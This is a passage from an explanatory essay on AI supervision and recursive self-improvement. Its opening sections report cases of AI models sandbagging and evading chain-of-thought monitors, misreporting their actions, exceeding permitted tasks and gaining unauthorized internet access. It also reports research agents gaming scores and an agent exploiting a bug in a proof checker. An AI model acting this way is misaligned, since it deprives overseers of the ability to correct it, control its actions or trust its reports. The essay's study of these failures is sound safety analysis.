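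In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that chains of thought were becoming less reliable as evidence and that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra was hiding secret reasoning inside ordinary text.

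OpenAI also said that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both claims can be true, but the first makes the second harder to interpret, because a monitor that relies partly on what a model writes about its intentions will raise fewer flags when the model behaves better and also when it reveals less. In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations, however, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

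Some experts worry more about the models that will follow. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, called for an industry-wide standard to keep models' reasoning readable. Supervisors could lose this evidence through such a design choice even if models became no smarter.

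Later that month, supervision worked to the extent that OpenAI's internal tests found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had it, and the company shelved the October release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint reported that she described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily on hard tasks may also be more willing to exceed its instructions.

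This shows that people can detect deception in a model that is better than they are at many things, and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of it. It can't show how much deception the tests missed.

In another incident that month, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. That delay may be tolerable with today's systems, but a much faster agent could do a great deal in that time.

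### Faults that researchers can already measure

AI may also improve supervision by doing some of the research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner worked with Anthropic.

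Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write a short paper about it and use it to train the smaller model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on several tests whose questions the agents never saw, and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. If a method failed to improve the model on even one test of the fault, its overall score was zero.

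The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also improved the model on another test the agents didn't know about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose an idea. On the seven faults these researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favours the agents, though, because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers couldn't, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

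The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the study reported. But the figure covers only cheating the monitor detected, and the monitor ran on Claude, as the agents did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

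These results don't contradict the failures of supervision earlier in the year, because the agents were working on faults that researchers already knew how to measure. A test score is weaker evidence than a formal proof, since a model can pass a test of honesty and still deceive people elsewhere. But a score lets people judge the agents' work without understanding the method. Much of alignment research has no such test. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. The systems might produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither they nor people noticed, and everyone would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe.

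In most of the study, a strong model corrected much weaker ones, which is the reverse of what people would face with a superintelligence. In one early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 instead corrected a slightly more capable model, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated audit of all ten faults to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released after full training.

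This is the nearest thing so far to a working link in a chain of supervisors, but the two models were close in ability. Sonnet scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and the unfinished Opus scored 158. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to correct, so it couldn't reveal any others that the training left in place or made worse. Chen and colleagues tried only this one pair of models, so they can't say how quickly the method would break down if the supervisor were further behind.

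## How far above human level AI could go, and how quickly

A chain of supervisors works only if people have time to check each generation of AI before the next arrives. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, so that after seven generations AI is more than 100 times as capable as it was at the start. If each generation takes a year, people have seven years to test the systems and correct their methods. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before it, the same gain takes just under two years. The seventh generation then arrives less than six days after the sixth, which leaves almost no time to find a mistake before it matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

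### Whether progress would stop near human level

Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best human players. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. It used search to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, then trained the network on the results, which made the next round of search better. This process didn't depend on how well people play, so there was no reason for it to stop at their level.

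Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of systems. A machine's working memory, unlike a person's, can grow with its hardware. Identical copies of a system can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their networks.

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mostly from what people have written. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that this may create an "abstraction barrier", since a system that learns from human concepts may only be able to recombine them. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on just as much text, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis has proposed a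 similar test of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could produce his theory. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't settle this, because Alpöge chose the approach, whose main tools, theta lifts, already existed. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even if no single system could get past the barrier, a very large group of fast systems might still far exceed human organizations.

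Some tasks have a maximum possible performance, however intelligent the system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level routines that run on AI chips. If a routine already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Similarly, if a doctor reads 98 scans in 100 correctly, a perfect machine would be right only 1.02 times as often.

It can be hard to tell in advance how far AI could surpass people in a field. Experts first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a blunder, which suggests they had underestimated how much better than them a Go player could be. AI may end up far ahead of people in some fields and barely ahead in others. This uneven lead would give people little protection if AI were far ahead in hacking or military planning.

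Genewein and colleagues also say that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physics, logic and the time experiments take would still limit it. They concede that these limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. For example, no computer could search every possible game of chess, but programs play superbly without doing so.

### What 100 times the effective compute means

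Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10 times a year. Two years at that rate give 100 times the effective compute.

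The estimate is rough. Genewein and colleagues also cite research that puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would bring the total increase to about 500-fold in two years. If spending on hardware stopped growing, the yearly increase would fall to 4.5-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take about three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, or 28 to 30 points in two years. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. If better algorithms count the same as extra hardware, a hundredfold increase in effective compute should add

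6.5 × ln(100) ≈ 30 points

The two estimates agree well. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

Neither figure means that AI becomes 100 times as intelligent in two years. The factor of 100 is a true ratio, but it measures what goes into AI. The index measures results, but its zero is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 160 points is an increase of 23%, but that percentage would change if Epoch added 1,000 points to every score. For convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the index, so 30 more points make a system about ten trillion times as capable. They note that the size of such numbers depends on the definition. The same two years of progress could therefore count as a factor of 1.23, 100 or ten trillion.

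AI could become far more powerful as a workforce even if no single system became any smarter, because developers could also use extra effective compute to run more copies of a system. If the trend continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold, and for every AI system running today, people could run more copies than there are human beings. Even without further growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall by at least a factor of four each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

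### Four pathways and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues published their report in June 2026 and have since revised it. They describe four pathways from AI at the level of a median human to superintelligence, which could all operate at once:

- **Scaling:** developers keep increasing computing power, data and the size of models.
- **New methods:** researchers replace or greatly change today's way of training large neural networks.
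- **Groups:** many systems work together as companies or markets do, and achieve more than any of them could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI helps to build better AI.

They also list seven obstacles, along with developments that might overcome each one.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training material | Simulations and data that AI generates |
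| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Current methods | Today's neural networks prove inadequate | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | Large numbers of capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form new basic concepts | Learning by interacting with the world, or large groups |
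| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests that AI helps to create |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Scaling depends most on data and resources. Some researchers expect developers to run out of high-quality text later this decade. A method that needed less data or energy would ease these limits, but nobody can forecast when someone will find one. Groups of AI systems could get around the limits of individual systems by dividing up the work. But human groups gain a great deal from members with different skills, and it isn't clear how much a group of near-identical models would gain beyond speed.

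Recursive improvement is especially vulnerable to the evaluation problem, because a system can't reliably improve itself without a good measure of improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. An improvement loop that relied on this checker would have rewarded agents for cheating rather than for getting better at mathematics.

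Some agents in the study objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the group could have contained the cheating if these agents had been able to punish cheaters or call in the experimenters. This modestly supports Drexler's idea of using AI systems to expose one another, provided someone acts on their reports.

Genewein and colleagues conclude only that nobody can rule out further acceleration, without predicting which pathway will succeed or how serious each obstacle will be. Even this weak conclusion makes it unwise to rely on a plan that works only if progress is slow.

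### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

Whether he was right depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. One can write the rate of growth as

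d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*p*

where *I* is the capability of AI and *k* is a positive constant. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is more than 1, each takes less time. When *p* is 2, for example, growth is hyperbolic and follows

*I*(*t*) = *I*(0) / (1 − *t*/*T*)

Here capability becomes infinite at time *T*. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on, then *T* is two years. Real capability can't become infinite, so growth would have to slow before *T*. Good's argument gives a reason to think *p* is above zero, since better machines would help to design machines, but it doesn't show that *p* is above 1.

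Hyperbolic growth would also widen the gap between companies. In this example, a company three months behind the leader would have 86% of the leader's capability after six months, but only about 14% two weeks before the end. Proposals to have rival systems check one another require those systems to be similar in ability, so the proposals could fail when people need them most.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the claim of such growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. In a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad notes that advocates often envision machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people. Reaching that level would require rapid growth to continue through many doublings, but many things grow quickly for a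 while and then slow down. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, a year when it was about 8 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

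Thorstad also questions whether machine intelligence has grown as fast as computer hardware. The capacity of computer chips doubled roughly every two years for 50 years, an increase of about 33-million-fold, and he asks in what sense the intelligence of machines could have grown that much. According to a summary of his paper, he thinks hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which contradicts Bostrom's assumption that intelligence has been doubling every 18 months.

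These are good reasons not to assume that *p* is above 1, but they don't show that it is below 1. Drug companies and farm laboratories couldn't make their researchers more capable with each discovery. Suppose that doubling AI's capability doubles the output of AI researchers but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. The next doubling will then take 75% as long as the last one, even though ideas have become harder to find. If the next doubling is three times as hard, it will take 50% longer than the last one.

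Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly AI could make up for research getting harder. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost in about 15 months. Chip-making has needed the same increase in researchers since the 1970s. They add that the AI researchers would still have to wait for experimental results.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author argue that people should take the singularity hypothesis more seriously than recent critics have. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the middle position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to affect safety. Even the middle position gives reason to worry about whether people could stay in control, because supervisors would fall behind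 if AI improved faster than they could check it, even if its growth had limits.

### Whether AI is already speeding itself up

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

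These findings are compatible, because the share of research that AI leads is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people stopped adding researchers and computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Automating AI research wouldn't be enough to cause it, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI systems doing the research improved. This is a gap in Alexandr Wang's argument from the Riemann Hypothesis, in which he concludes that recursive self-improvement can begin because models can automate AI research.

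Their simplest test follows one trip around the loop:

1. Better algorithms raise AI's score on the Epoch index. Multiplying their efficiency by *e* adds about 6.5 points.
2. Each extra point makes research more productive by some fraction *x*.
3. More productive research leads to better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that they rise in proportion.

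The loop sustains itself if 6.5 × *x* is greater than 1, so each point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the real figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume there was little or no gain in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The index has risen 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet.

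The true figure could easily be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a faster engineer still has to wait for experiments. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate, not used in the calculation, that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that much extra effort brings only the usual progress, the threshold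 is higher than 15%. The answer of "not yet" is therefore only tentative, and the calculation is useful mainly because it shows what companies would need to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues think any acceleration would probably begin with narrow abilities. AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and making software run faster, without improving much at messier work. Acceleration from narrow abilities may also stop. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

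Computing power for experiments is another possible bottleneck. About 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. A thousand brilliant AI researchers would achieve much less if they had to share the same chips for their experiments.

Forecasters distinguish between automating AI research and accelerating it. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. These forecasts are compatible, although the survey predates the advances of 2026.

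*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI progress can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it speed up, and that rapid progress is not always self-sustaining. If companies share their improvements, progress can become self-sustaining across the industry even when it hasn't at any single company. Supervisors who wait for a visible jump in capability may therefore wait too long. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

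The speed of progress also depends on what people allow. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company can also hold back a model it has already built, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Genewein and colleagues warn that competition discourages such restraint, because a company or country that slows down alone may lose influence to those that don't.
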